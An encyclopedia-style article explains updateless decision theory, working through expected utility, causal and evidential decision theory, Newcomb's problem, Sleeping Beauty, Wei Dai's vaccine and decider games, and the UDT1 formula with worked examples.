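# Updateless decision theory and uncertainty about where one is in the world

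## Decision theory, conditioning and uncertainty about where one is

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. On the usual view, an agent learns what she can about her situation, revises her beliefs, and then picks the act that looks best. On Dai's view, she should find the complete plan, covering everything she might have observed, that looked best beforehand, and then carry out the part that applies to her situation. The two procedures lead to the same act in most everyday choices. They can lead to different acts when someone else has predicted what the agent will do, or when she does not know where she is, what time it is, or which of several copies of herself she is.

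### Expected utility, conditioning and policies

Decision theorists describe a choice by listing the acts open to an agent, the states the world might be in, and the outcome of each act in each state. They give every outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

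The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing has a utility of 1 for her if she studies and 5 if she does not; failing has a utility of −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. She might instead conclude that studying is wasted effort because, whether she passes or fails, she would rather have had the free time. That argument ignores how the probability of passing depends on whether she studies.

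The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), equals P(A & B) divided by P(B), if P(B) is above zero. An agent's prior consists of the probabilities she assigns before taking a given body of evidence into account. If she then learns B and nothing more, the standard rule, called conditioning or updating, is to replace each P(A) with P(A | B).

An act is what the agent does on one occasion. A policy is a rule that assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to every observation she might make. She can choose a policy in advance, using her prior, or wait for the observation, condition on it and choose an act. The two methods usually give the same result.

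An urn contains five red and five white balls. Someone draws a ball, shows it to a player, puts it aside and offers her $9 if she correctly names the colour of the next one. Her utility is proportional to money. If she decides after seeing a red ball, she gives red a probability of 4/9 and white 5/9, so naming white has an expected value of $5 and naming red $4. After a white ball the figures swap. Either way, she should name the colour that was not drawn.

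Now suppose she has to write down a policy before the first draw. By her prior, always naming red is worth $4.50, and so is always naming white. Repeating the first colour wins only if the two balls match, which has probability 4/9, so that policy is worth $4. Naming the opposite colour is worth $5, which makes it the best policy, and she would have chosen the same acts after conditioning on the first draw.

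The general reason is visible in the formula for the expected utility of a policy π, where π(o) is the act that π gives for observation o:

EU(π) = Σₒ P(o) · Σₛ P(s | o) · U(π(o), s)

Each observation has its own term in the sum, and the term for "red" depends only on what the player does after seeing red. She can therefore maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately, which is what an agent who conditions does. The argument assumes that what she would do after a red ball does not affect the probabilities or payoffs in the cases where the first ball is white. This is true of draws from an urn, but it may not be true if a being predicts her choices and pays her accordingly.

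Dai used the same urn in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post on the forum LessWrong in which he first set out his theory. In his version, the agent states a probability of red before each of the ten draws and receives a score for accuracy. The best answers are the ordinary Bayesian ones, and Dai's point was that his theory reproduces them without an explicit conditioning step.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

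Studying helps the student pass, and it is also evidence that she will pass. Philosophers disagree about which of these two relations the definition of expected utility should use.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it:

EDT: EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · U(A & Sᵢ)

Here the Sᵢ are the possible states. The trouble, for critics, is that one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the case of a coin with an unknown bias: heads on the first toss is a reason to expect heads on the second, yet the first toss does nothing to the second. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Robert Stalnaker suggested one way of writing this down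 in a letter of 1972:

CDT: EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) · U(A & Sᵢ)

A > Sᵢ means "if the agent were to do A, then Sᵢ would obtain". If her act has no influence on the state, P(A > Sᵢ) equals P(Sᵢ). David Lewis later gave a version without these conditionals, which averages over complete hypotheses about how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. The differences between such versions do not matter for the cases below.

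### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which CDT and EDT conflict is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). She knows that a reliable predictor has already forecast her choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and nothing if it forecast two-boxing.

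| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose first that she follows EDT, that she thinks the predictor is right with probability p whichever act she performs, and that her utility is proportional to money. One-boxing has an expected utility of 1,000,000p. Two-boxing brings $1,001,000 if the predictor is wrong and $1,000 if the predictor is right, so its expected utility is 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p, or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. At 95% accuracy the figures are 950,000 for one box and 51,000 for both. One-boxing comes out ahead whenever

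1,000,000p > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, that is, p > 0.5005.

One-boxing and two-boxing break even when the predictor is right 50.05% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, stated the result more generally. If r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, the threshold is (1 + r)/2. The predictor's accuracy can differ between one-boxers and two-boxers, since only the average of the two accuracies matters.

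Under CDT, the predictor's accuracy does not affect which choice is better. The agent cannot now change whether the money is in the opaque box. If q is her probability that it is there, one-boxing has an expected value of 1,000,000q and two-boxing has an expected value of 1,000,000q + 1,000, which is larger by 1,000 for every value of q. This was Lewis's reason for taking the thousand however good the predictor might be.

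Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while most of those who take both leave with a thousand. The usual answer is that the one-boxers had better options. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them with business-class passengers, who are richer on average than other travellers but did not become rich by flying business class. The same book sets out what is perhaps the most troubling argument for two-boxing. Suppose a friend can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whatever the friend sees, she will advise taking both boxes. An agent who one-boxes therefore does so knowing that a better-informed friend would advise against it.

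Philosophers remain divided on Newcomb's problem. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 respondents who answered the question favoured two-boxing, 31% favoured one-boxing, and about 31% gave some other answer. Support for two-boxing was much higher among the 48 decision theorists in the breakdown in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, of whom 73% favoured it and 21% favoured one-boxing.

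The predictor in the puzzle could work by simulation, without any mysterious powers. Lewis remarked that the best predictive process of all is to make a replica of the agent, put it in a replica of her predicament, and see what it does. The replica might be a pattern of bits in a computer. But if it is good enough, the agent may be unable to tell whether she is the original or the replica.

### Uncertainty about one's place in the world

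Most uncertainty is about which world is actual. Someone who does not know how a coin landed is unsure whether she lives in a world where it landed heads or one where it landed tails, and the answer is the same for everybody. Indexical uncertainty is about who, where or when one is, and it can remain even when an agent knows every fact about the world.

*De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* (Milano 2018) gives the example of Ann, who cannot read her watch because the glass fogged up in the shower. Ann knows which times the watch will show and in what order, but not which of them it is showing now, and no further information about that sequence would help her. Milano also retells a story by the philosopher John Perry, who once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He knew that a shopper with a torn sack was making a mess, and he looked for that shopper until he realised that it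 was him.

In philosophy, a possible world is a complete description of how things might objectively be. Such descriptions are too coarse for Ann's question, because the same world contains both the moment when her watch shows 7:05 and the moment when it shows 7:06. Philosophers therefore use centred worlds, each a possible world with a marked position in it, such as a person and a time. Ann is uncertain between centred worlds that share the same possible world. It is harder to say whether she can treat probabilities over centred worlds just like other probabilities.

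The best-known test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) brought to wide attention in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers tell Beauty that they will put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? One answer is 1/2, because she was sure all along that she would wake at least once and seems to have learned nothing about the coin. The other is 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of wakings would follow heads. Elga argued for 1/3 without appeal to repetition. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so those two possibilities are equally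 probable. If she learned that it was Monday, heads should have a probability of 1/2, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin after the Monday waking. Monday with heads is then as probable as Monday with tails, so all three possibilities are equally probable and heads has a probability of 1/3. *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) reports that most published positions favour 1/3, while defenders of 1/2 disagree about whether Beauty should become more confident of heads on hearing that it is Monday.

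Elga noted an odd consequence of his answer. On Sunday Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2, but she is certain that she will give it 1/3 on Monday, even though she expects to learn nothing in between that rules out any possible world. A person who can foresee such a shift in her probabilities may also foresee that she will later reject her own plans.

### Plans that look wrong later

In game theory, an agent is dynamically inconsistent when its earlier and later selves disagree about what the later self should do. LessWrong's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives the example of someone who resolves on Tuesday not to drink the whisky she may buy on Wednesday, then buys it and drinks it. Wanting different things on different days does not count if no plan is broken, as when someone doesn't feel like swimming on Tuesday but goes swimming on Wednesday.

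In the familiar cases, the agent's preferences are at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who always means to save for retirement but, as each opportunity approaches, prefers one more small indulgence. Rewards gain value for her as they come near, so over time she switches from preferring the large late reward to preferring the small early one. A steadier attitude to the future would solve the problem.

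Newcomb's problem produces a similar conflict in someone whose preferences never change. Suppose a causal decision theorist hears about the game before the predictor has studied her, and can bind herself now to a later choice. Binding herself to take one box would cause the predictor to expect that choice. At 95% accuracy, committing to one box is worth $950,000 and committing to both is worth $51,000, so by CDT she should commit to one box. If she can't bind herself, then by CDT she should take both boxes when the time comes, because her choice can no longer affect the prediction.

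Causal decision theorists know this and do not regard it as a refutation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and still irrational to one-box, because they judge the act taking the agent's present circumstances as given, including any failure to prepare.

An agent who follows EDT would take one box at either time, but she would sometimes pay to avoid free information. Suppose the predictor threatens to show her the contents of the opaque box unless she pays $100,000. If she looks, her choice will no longer be evidence about the contents, and she will take both boxes whatever she sees. Because she expects to do this, she must think the box is probably empty, and her expected payoff is $51,000. If she pays and doesn't look, she will take one box, for an expected $850,000 after the payment. *Belief, Desire,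 and Rational Choice* credits Brian Skyrms with the observation that by EDT she should pay. Her only reason to pay is that she knows what she would do after conditioning on the information.

According to LessWrong's reference page on updateless decision theory (UDT), the fundamental problem the theory is meant to solve is dynamic inconsistency. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Wei Dai's first post on the theory to 13 August 2009 and his correction of it, UDT1.1, to 18 February 2010. The theory got its name sometime after the first post.

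## Why probabilities of location break expected utility

Dai had been thinking about copies of minds for twelve years before he proposed UDT. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists his message "copying related probability question", sent to the Extropians mailing list in September 1997. In January 1998 he announced the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. If they do, many of them contain someone in exactly the agent's state of mind, and much of her apparent uncertainty about the world becomes uncertainty about where she is in it.

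At first he looked for the right probabilities. In January 1999 he proposed what others later called UDASSA, which treats an observer's present experience as a random draw from all experiences, weighted toward those that a short computer program can pick out. By 2007 he was posting arguments against it. The timeline also lists "no need for anthropic reasoning" from 2001 and "a framework for multiverse decision theory" from 2002. Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer in a certain position. To judge by the titles, he was moving from what an agent should believe about her location to what she should do.

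In June 2012 Dai published a *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*. It includes Newcomb's problem, Sleeping Beauty, the absent-minded driver (a motorist who cannot tell which of two exits he has reached), the Doomsday argument (which infers from one's place in the order of human births that humanity may end fairly soon) and decision making for minds that can copy themselves.

### The argument from independence

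Dai (2009) argued in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* that expected utility may not apply to uncertainty about location. He wrote this two months before his first account of updateless decision theory. He had searched for earlier discussions, found none, and asked LessWrong's readers whether he was missing something.

The axiom of independence is one of four conditions on preferences between gambles from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility. For any A, B and C, and any probability p above zero:

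A ≻ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C

Here ≻ means "is preferred to", and pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails", and should still do so if wine replaces the water in both gambles.

The usual reason for accepting this is that the coin lands only one way. If it lands heads, the drink she would have had on tails never exists and cannot spoil the tea. An agent can therefore work out the utility of her act in each possible world separately and average the results.

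Now let p be the probability of being at one location in a world rather than another, for example of being the original and not the copy. Both locations are real, so they can interact. The interaction may be physical, in which case the outcome of a choice at one location depends on what happens at the other. Or the locations may interact only in the agent's preferences, because she cares about the combination of what happens at both. Then what happens at one location has no utility of its own.

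If she lets A and C stand for everything that happens in the whole world, then pA + (1 − p)C assigns two different complete histories to the same world, which Dai called nonsensical. He concluded that a "probability of being at a location" would have to get its meaning from its role in some extended decision theory. He wrote that until someone supplied such a theory, it was not completely clear what people were disagreeing about when they argued over Sleeping Beauty. A later suggestion is that such numbers measure how much the agent cares about each location.

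### The vaccine game

In Dai's example, someone copies an agent while she sleeps. The original and the clone wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. The agent wants at least one of the two to get an effective vaccine.

Suppose exactly one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to work. The original and the clone are in the same state of mind, so they press the same button.

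| Both press | Original gets | Clone gets | Chance that at least one is immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | vaccine A | vaccine A | 1/2 |
| B | vaccine B | vaccine B | 1/2 |
| C | vaccine A | vaccine B | 1 |

C is clearly the best button, but averaging over locations cannot rank it above both A and B. Let *a* be the utility of "I get vaccine A", *b* the utility of "I get vaccine B", and p the probability of being the original. Pressing A has expected utility *a*, pressing B has *b*, and pressing C has p*a* + (1 − p)*b*. C's expected utility is a weighted average of the other two, so it cannot exceed both, whatever values she assigns to *a* and *b*.

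There are no correct values to choose in any case. If her counterpart gets vaccine A, she would rather have B, and if her counterpart gets B, she would rather have A. Dai showed the clash with independence by putting A, and then B, in the place of C in the axiom, which gives:

pA + (1 − p)A ≻ pB + (1 − p)A if and only if pA + (1 − p)B ≻ pB + (1 − p)B

Let the first term of each gamble be what happens in the original's room and the second be what happens in the clone's. The left side then holds only if the agent prefers vaccine A in both rooms to one of each, and she does not. The right side holds only if she prefers one of each to vaccine B in both rooms, and she does. Independence requires her to have both preferences or neither.

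Suppose instead that the consequence of pressing A is "both of us get vaccine A". If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, pressing A has expected utility p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × 1/2 = 1/2, and pressing C has expected utility p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1. Pressing C is the right choice, but p has cancelled out, so the agent would press C whether she was 1% or 99% confident that she is the original, or had no opinion.

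Many years later, when a reader questioned the example, Dai conceded part of the point. He thought he had been assuming CDT, which considers only what the agent's own press causes, an even chance of vaccine A or vaccine B for herself. Under EDT, pressing C is also strong evidence that the other will press C, so she faces a 50% chance that she gets A and the other gets B, and a 50% chance of the reverse. This is not a mixture of "both get A" and "both get B", so she can prefer it to either without violating independence. Dai now thought the vaccine game counted more against CDT than against independence, though he still thought the argument from physical interaction seemed to work.

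The concession preserves the axiom by making each outcome cover both rooms, so the probability of being in one of them is no longer needed.

### Amnesia, better descriptions and game theory

A commenter on Dai's post gave an example of physical interaction. A player enters a room with two buttons. Each press of X pays $100 with probability p. Each press of Y pays $150 with the same probability, but Y can pay only once. After her first press, someone erases her memory and sends her in again. She cannot tell the visits apart, so she presses the same button both times unless she randomizes.

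Two presses of X are worth 2p × $100, or $200p. Two presses of Y are worth $150 × (1 − (1 − p)²), or $(300p − 150p²). Y is worth more only when p is below 2/3. At p = 0.9, X is worth $180 and Y $148.50, even though Y has the larger prize and the same stated odds.

The commenter did not think this refuted the axiom. Pressing Y has less than a p chance of winning the prize, because the prize may already be gone. The corrected chance is p(1 − p/2), which makes the calculation come out right. However, the correction depends on what the player does on her other visit. If she pressed X on that visit, no correction would be needed. She can't calculate the odds for Y until she has chosen a policy, so she can't use those odds to choose one.

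Another reader asked for a case without memory loss. The answer was that amnesia is only a convenient way to put one mind in the same state at two places, and that a second person can replace the second visit if neither player knows who goes first. Suppose the two players share their winnings and agree on a plan beforehand. The plan is worth $200p if both press X, $(300p − 150p²) if both press Y, and $250p if they press one each. Both pressing Y is now the best plan only when p is below 1/3. The value of one player's press still depends on the other's, even though nobody forgets anything.

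Some critics thought the problem came from how the states were described. One argued that being at a different location means being in a different world state, so the agent should compute the utility of each state as usual. He added that a theory could require agents to know which thing in the world they are. The reply was that this avoids the question, because someone could erase the memories of an upload (a mind running on a computer) and leave it unable to tell which thing it is.

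The first suggestion is better. It amounts to using centred worlds, which distinguish the original from the clone. But the agent still has to attach an outcome to each centred world. In the vaccine game, an outcome that covers one room has no fixed utility, and an outcome that covers both rooms is the same whichever person she is. Finer states help when locations don't interact. If the agent cared only about her own immunity, "I get vaccine A" would have a definite utility, and she could average over locations without a problem. Dai's argument therefore applies only when locations interact.

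Another commenter turned the vaccine game into a puzzle for two strangers and asked what was so interesting about it. Each stranger has buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number", and both win $100 if their buttons select different numbers. Dai agreed that the paradox disappears in this version, because game theory accounts for how players' choices interact. But the solution doesn't use the probability of being in room 1, and Dai wanted to know what such probabilities were for.

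### Trade between possible worlds

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, thought Dai had not gone far enough. He believed that independence is only an approximation for any kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade if each can work out what the other would do.

The discussion included a small model of such a trade. A fair coin toss determines whether agent A or agent B exists. Whichever exists can produce one unit of what it values or two units of what the other values. Before the toss, each can expect half a unit if both would serve themselves, or a whole unit if both would serve each other. How good it is for A to be generous in its own world therefore depends on what B would have done in the other.

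A critic answered that this was a prisoner's dilemma spread across two worlds, with no explanation of why either agent would cooperate. The objection has some force, because once A exists, it knows that B does not and that it won't be repaid. In the vaccine game, both rooms are real, so the agent needs no special reason to care about the other one. Nesov's extension also assumes that the agent should keep giving weight to possibilities she knows did not happen.

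Nesov also outlined a kind of theory in which an agent would compare whole strategies, covering every situation she might be in, and then play her part in the best one. Uncertainty about location would constrain which strategies she could choose, because she would have to act the same way in situations she couldn't tell apart.

### The decider game

In *Outlawing Anthropics: An Updateless Dilemma* (2009), LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a case where a strategy conflicts with the agents who carry it out. If a coin lands heads, eighteen copies of an agent wake in green rooms and two in red ones. If it lands tails, the numbers are reversed. Someone asks every copy in a green room whether to pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room, and makes these transfers only if they all agree. The agent cares about all her copies.

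Before the toss, the policy of agreeing is worth 0.5 × (18 − 6) + 0.5 × (2 − 54) = −$20. When she wakes in a green room, she becomes 90% confident of heads, and agreeing now seems to be worth 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−52) = $5.60.

A commenter called Psy-Kosh pointed out that the copies are unnecessary, since twenty people drawing marbles from a bucket would face the same problem. The LessWrong discussion *has anyone solved psykoshs nonanthropic problem* opens with a simpler version. Ten people want as much money as possible to go to a charity. They go to separate rooms, and an organizer tosses a fair coin. The organizer then randomly picks one of them as the decider if the coin lands heads, or nine if it lands tails. Each person learns whether she is a decider, but nothing about the others, and each decider says "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say yea, the charity gets $1,000 on tails and $100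 on heads. If they all say nay, it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

Beforehand, a plan to say yea is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = $550, so the group should plan to say nay for $700. Now one of them learns that she is a decider. Her probability of tails becomes

P(tails | decider) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and yea seems to be worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910. Every decider can make the same calculation, so each has a reason to abandon a plan that they all rightly preferred.

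Neither calculation contains an arithmetical mistake, and 90% is the correct probability. Setting out one participant's possible situations shows where the two part company.

| Her situation | Probability | Donation if deciders say yea | Donation if deciders say nay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider, tails | 0.45 | $1,000 | $700 |
| Decider, heads | 0.05 | $100 | $700 |
| Not a decider, tails | 0.05 | $1,000 | $700 |
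| Not a decider, heads | 0.45 | $100 | $700 |

A policy of yea is worth $910 on average in the first two rows, where she is a decider, but only $190 in the last two, where she is not and the coin has therefore probably landed heads. The two pairs of rows are equally likely, so the overall average is the original $550. A decider who conditions on her new information ignores the last two rows, yet whoever decides in those rows would have the same reason to say yea. One participant in the discussion similarly said that the decider has forgotten the cases in which she isn't chosen.

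Others questioned the $910, which assumes that the other deciders will say yea if she does. Let r be the probability that, on tails, the other eight all say yea. Her own yea is then worth 10 + 900r dollars. If she expects everyone else to keep to the plan and say nay, r is 0, so yea is worth $10 and nay $700. She therefore keeps to the plan, even though she has updated on being a decider. The reversal requires both conditioning on being a decider and treating the others' choices as correlated with one's own. An agent who follows EDT and believes that the others reason as she does will do both. *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, a later reply to Yudkowsky's dilemma, also disputes the claim that standard probability and decision theory give the wrong answer here.

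This rescue is incomplete, because the worse plan is just as stable under CDT. If a decider expects the others to say yea, then yea has an expected value of $910 and nay only $70, since on tails a single nay would cause a disagreement and forfeit the donation. So she would also stick to a plan to say yea, although at the start everyone would have preferred the plan to say nay.

Another proposal, similar to one the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky, divides the credit for a decision among those who make it. With nine deciders on tails, yea is worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 to each, and nay is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140. Nay wins by the same ratio as it did beforehand, because dividing by nine cancels the shift in probability from even odds to nine to one. The reason for dividing by nine is less clear, since on tails any one decider could reduce the donation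 from $1,000 to nothing, so she seems fully responsible.

A more promising proposal in the discussion treats the deciders as a single collective agent. The collective would be told that it decides however the coin landed, so it learns nothing about the coin and keeps its probability of tails at 1/2. This gives the right plan without adjusting for responsibility, provided that the deciders' choices match.

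*SUDT*, which presents a toy version of updateless reasoning, classes the game as a type of counterfactual mugging. In that puzzle, a predictor asks the agent for $100 after a coin lands one way. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would hand over the $100 when asked. In both problems, the best plan gives weight to a case that the agent knows is not her own.

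### Acts, policies and independence

It is still disputed whether such an agent has given up independence. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, starts from Peter Hammond's 1988 theorem that an agent satisfies independence if she always carries out her plans and if her choice at each stage depends only on what is still possible. Decision theorists call the second condition consequentialism, which here has nothing to do with ethics. An agent who keeps to her plans but gives up consequentialism could therefore violate independence and still avoid the usual trap, in which someone makes her pay to adopt a plan and then pay again to abandon it. A decider who says nay because of what yea would have cost in the other half of the table keeps to her plan and gives up consequentialism.

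The post uses UDT to support its case against independence. It cites a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, who wrote that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once an observation rules them out. Dai confirmed the connection in the comments on the 2026 post, writing that UDT came partly from asking what happens without independence. He credited Nesov with extending the point beyond uncertainty about location.

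Another commenter denied that UDT violates the independence axiom. An agent who follows UDT still has a numerical utility function and obeys independence when choosing among policies. The decider game supports this, since 700 and 550 are ordinary expected values calculated from the prior probability of a fair coin. Independence fails for single acts, because the value of saying yea depends on what the same policy would do for people in another situation.

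Dai regarded expected utility as provisional even for policies. The 2009 version of UDT used it to handle uncertainty about mathematics, with a note that this was a temporary placeholder. In 2026 he wrote that, as far as he knew, what should replace it was still an open problem.

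## How updateless decision theory chooses

Dai's theory starts from the agent's decision procedure instead of her location. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* he asked readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and a bit string, X, that records all its memories and sensory data. It must return another string, Y, as its decision. It can't choose Y just by running S, because Dai's question was what S should be. He later named this version of the theory UDT1.

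### What follows from an output

If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S as a subroutine with input X receives Y, and someone who knows the rest of such a program can trace what it does next. Dai called these effects the computational consequences of Y.

S's output also has consequences for some programs that never call S. Such a program might call a different subroutine, S′, that always gives the same output as S. Two pocket calculators of different makes are related in this way. No signal passes between them, but if both work, they show the same answer to 7 × 8. The relationship can also be looser, as when S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or agrees with S on only some inputs. Dai called these effects logical consequences.

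He then treated the physical universe as a world program that calls S with input X wherever the universe contains the agent with exactly those memories and perceptions. There may be several such calls, for instance in the rooms of an original and a clone, or on two mornings that the agent cannot tell apart. The algorithm finds all of these calls and returns the output whose combined effect it prefers, so it doesn't have to decide which one it is answering.

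### The formula

The agent usually does not know which program describes her universe, so Dai gave S a list of world programs, P₁, P₂ and so on. An execution history of a program is a complete record of one way it might run. E stands for a combination of histories, one for each program, and a utility function U assigns each combination a number.

S also needs to know how the programs would run if it returned a given output. Dai assigned this job to a component he called mathematical intuition. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a short note that restates the theory formally, writes it as a function M. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would have the histories in E if the algorithm returned Y on input X. UDT1 computes

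EU(Y) = Σₑ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

for every possible output, with the sum running over all combinations E, and returns the Y with the highest total.

These probabilities are about mathematics, since the way a fully specified program runs is a mathematical fact. The agent's uncertainty about which universe is hers enters through U. If her preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, Dai noted, a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function for each of them can represent her preferences. With two programs:

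U(E₁, E₂) = w₁ · u₁(E₁) + w₂ · u₂(E₂)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are her prior, and nothing in the algorithm ever changes them.

To write the vaccine game in this form, let vaccine A work in P₁ and vaccine B in P₂, give each program a weight of 1/2, and let a history have a utility of 1 if at least one person becomes immune and 0 otherwise. Each program calls S twice with the same input, once for the original and once for the clone. "Press A" succeeds only in P₁ and "press B" only in P₂, so each has an expected utility of 1/2, while "press C" succeeds in both and has an expected utility of 1. This calculation doesn't use the probability of being the original, which cancelled out before.

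An observation matters in UDT1 because it determines which calls to S the agent is answering. Suppose P₂ never calls S with input X and does not otherwise depend on S's answer to X. Then P₂ contributes the same amount to EU(Y) whatever Y is, so the algorithm can ignore it. Dai pointed out that S does not need to set the probability of P₂ to zero and scale up the others, as an agent who conditions would.

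The two methods differ if P₂ depends on S's answer to X, for example because P₂ contains a predictor who works out what S would return. P₂ then affects the choice even though the agent's observation shows that she is not in it. This is why UDT1 pays the $100 in the counterfactual mugging.

### What Dai left open

Dai specified what mathematical intuition should produce but not how it works, and he called uncertainty about mathematics an open problem. He said a second major open problem was how to translate preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about programs. For example, someone who cares about her friends has to be able to find them in a program's execution history.

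Dai described the algorithm as a search through every possible output for simplicity, but he expected a real system to use something cleverer. He wrote about programs for the same reason, though he meant the theory to cover universes that no program could compute.

Dai suggested that by default the list should include every mathematical structure. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that all such structures physically exist, in what he calls the Level IV multiverse. Dai's reason for this default was that nobody can rule out Tegmark's proposal, and that an agent might care about mathematical structures whether or not they physically exist. He recognized that both open problems would then have to be solved in their most general form.

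M has no definition, so anyone who presents an example has to supply M's estimates. For the counterfactual mugging, Dai assumed that M would assign a sufficiently higher probability to the predictor expecting payment if S pays than if S doesn't, and he derived the decision from that. The formula shows how an agent should use such estimates, so a critic can accept it and still dispute what UDT1 would do in a particular case.

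### Predicting draws from an urn

In Dai's version of the urn with five red and five white balls, the agent states a probability x of red before each of the ten draws. She scores log₂ x if the ball is red and log₂(1 − x) if it is white, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and a confident mistake scores far below 0. The input to S is the list of colours drawn so far.

For the first two draws, a policy consists of three numbers: *a* is her prediction before the first draw, *b* her prediction after a red ball and *c* her prediction after a white one. By her prior, the sequences red-red and white-white each have a probability of 2/9, and red-white and white-red each have 5/18. The expected score of the policy is

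½ log₂ a + ½ log₂(1 − a)
+ 2/9 log₂ b + 5/18 log₂(1 − b)
+ 5/18 log₂ c + 2/9 log₂(1 − c)

Each line contains only one of the three numbers, so she can maximize the lines separately. An expression of the form u log x + v log(1 − x) is largest when x = u/(u + v). This gives *a* = 1/2, *b* = (4/18)/(9/18) = 4/9 and *c* = 5/9.

These are the ordinary Bayesian predictions, but the policy calculation gets 4/9 from 2/9 and 5/18, the prior probabilities of whole sequences. Conditioning on a red first ball would divide both by 1/2, the probability of drawing it, which would double every term in the second line and leave the best value of *b* unchanged.

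In a sample run that Dai printed, the ten balls came out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. After the seventh draw the agent knew that no red balls were left, so her last three predictions were perfect. Her total score was about −7.98, while someone who said 1/2 every time would have scored −10.

### When conditioning gives the same act

In the urn example, the agent remembers every earlier draw and nobody predicts her answers. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, described UDT in terms of what happens when such conditions fail. On this account, UDT amounts to choosing the strategy with the highest unconditional expected utility. An agent who conditions on her observations can find the same strategy if she never forgets anything and chance is the only other influence on events. If she has to act several times, she can work backwards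 from her last decision, provided the game is certain to end.

This method fails when the agent can forget, because she may face the same information twice in one run of events, and a single choice then takes effect both times. It also fails when there is a predictor, because the predictor responds to her strategy before she carries it out, or even if she never does.

Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, a series of posts about turning the theory into a usable algorithm, expresses the relationship in a formula. Let x be what the agent observes, y an act, g a policy, and f(x, y) the resulting utility. Then:

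max_y E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max_y f(x, y)] = max_g E[f(x, g(x))]

On the left, the agent chooses one act regardless of what she will observe. In the middle, she observes x and then picks the best act. On the right, she picks the best policy beforehand. In the earlier game with a $9 prize, always naming red is worth $4.50, and the other two methods are each worth $5.

The equality on the right requires the observations to have the same probabilities under every policy. If those probabilities depend on the policy, the best policy is worth at least as much as the one an agent would follow by optimizing after each observation, and may be worth more.

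Hanany and Klibanoff write that the main justification for Bayesian updating is that it keeps an agent dynamically consistent. But when a predictor responds to the agent's plan, updating can lead her to abandon it. When it does, this justification gives her no reason to update, though there may be other reasons.

### Logical consequences and the prior

UDT1 differs from causal decision theory (CDT) in that it evaluates an output by its logical consequences and does so from the prior. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) treats the corresponding ideas, logical counterfactuals and policy selection, as separate insights. A logical counterfactual concerns what would be true if an algorithm returned an output that it may not actually return.

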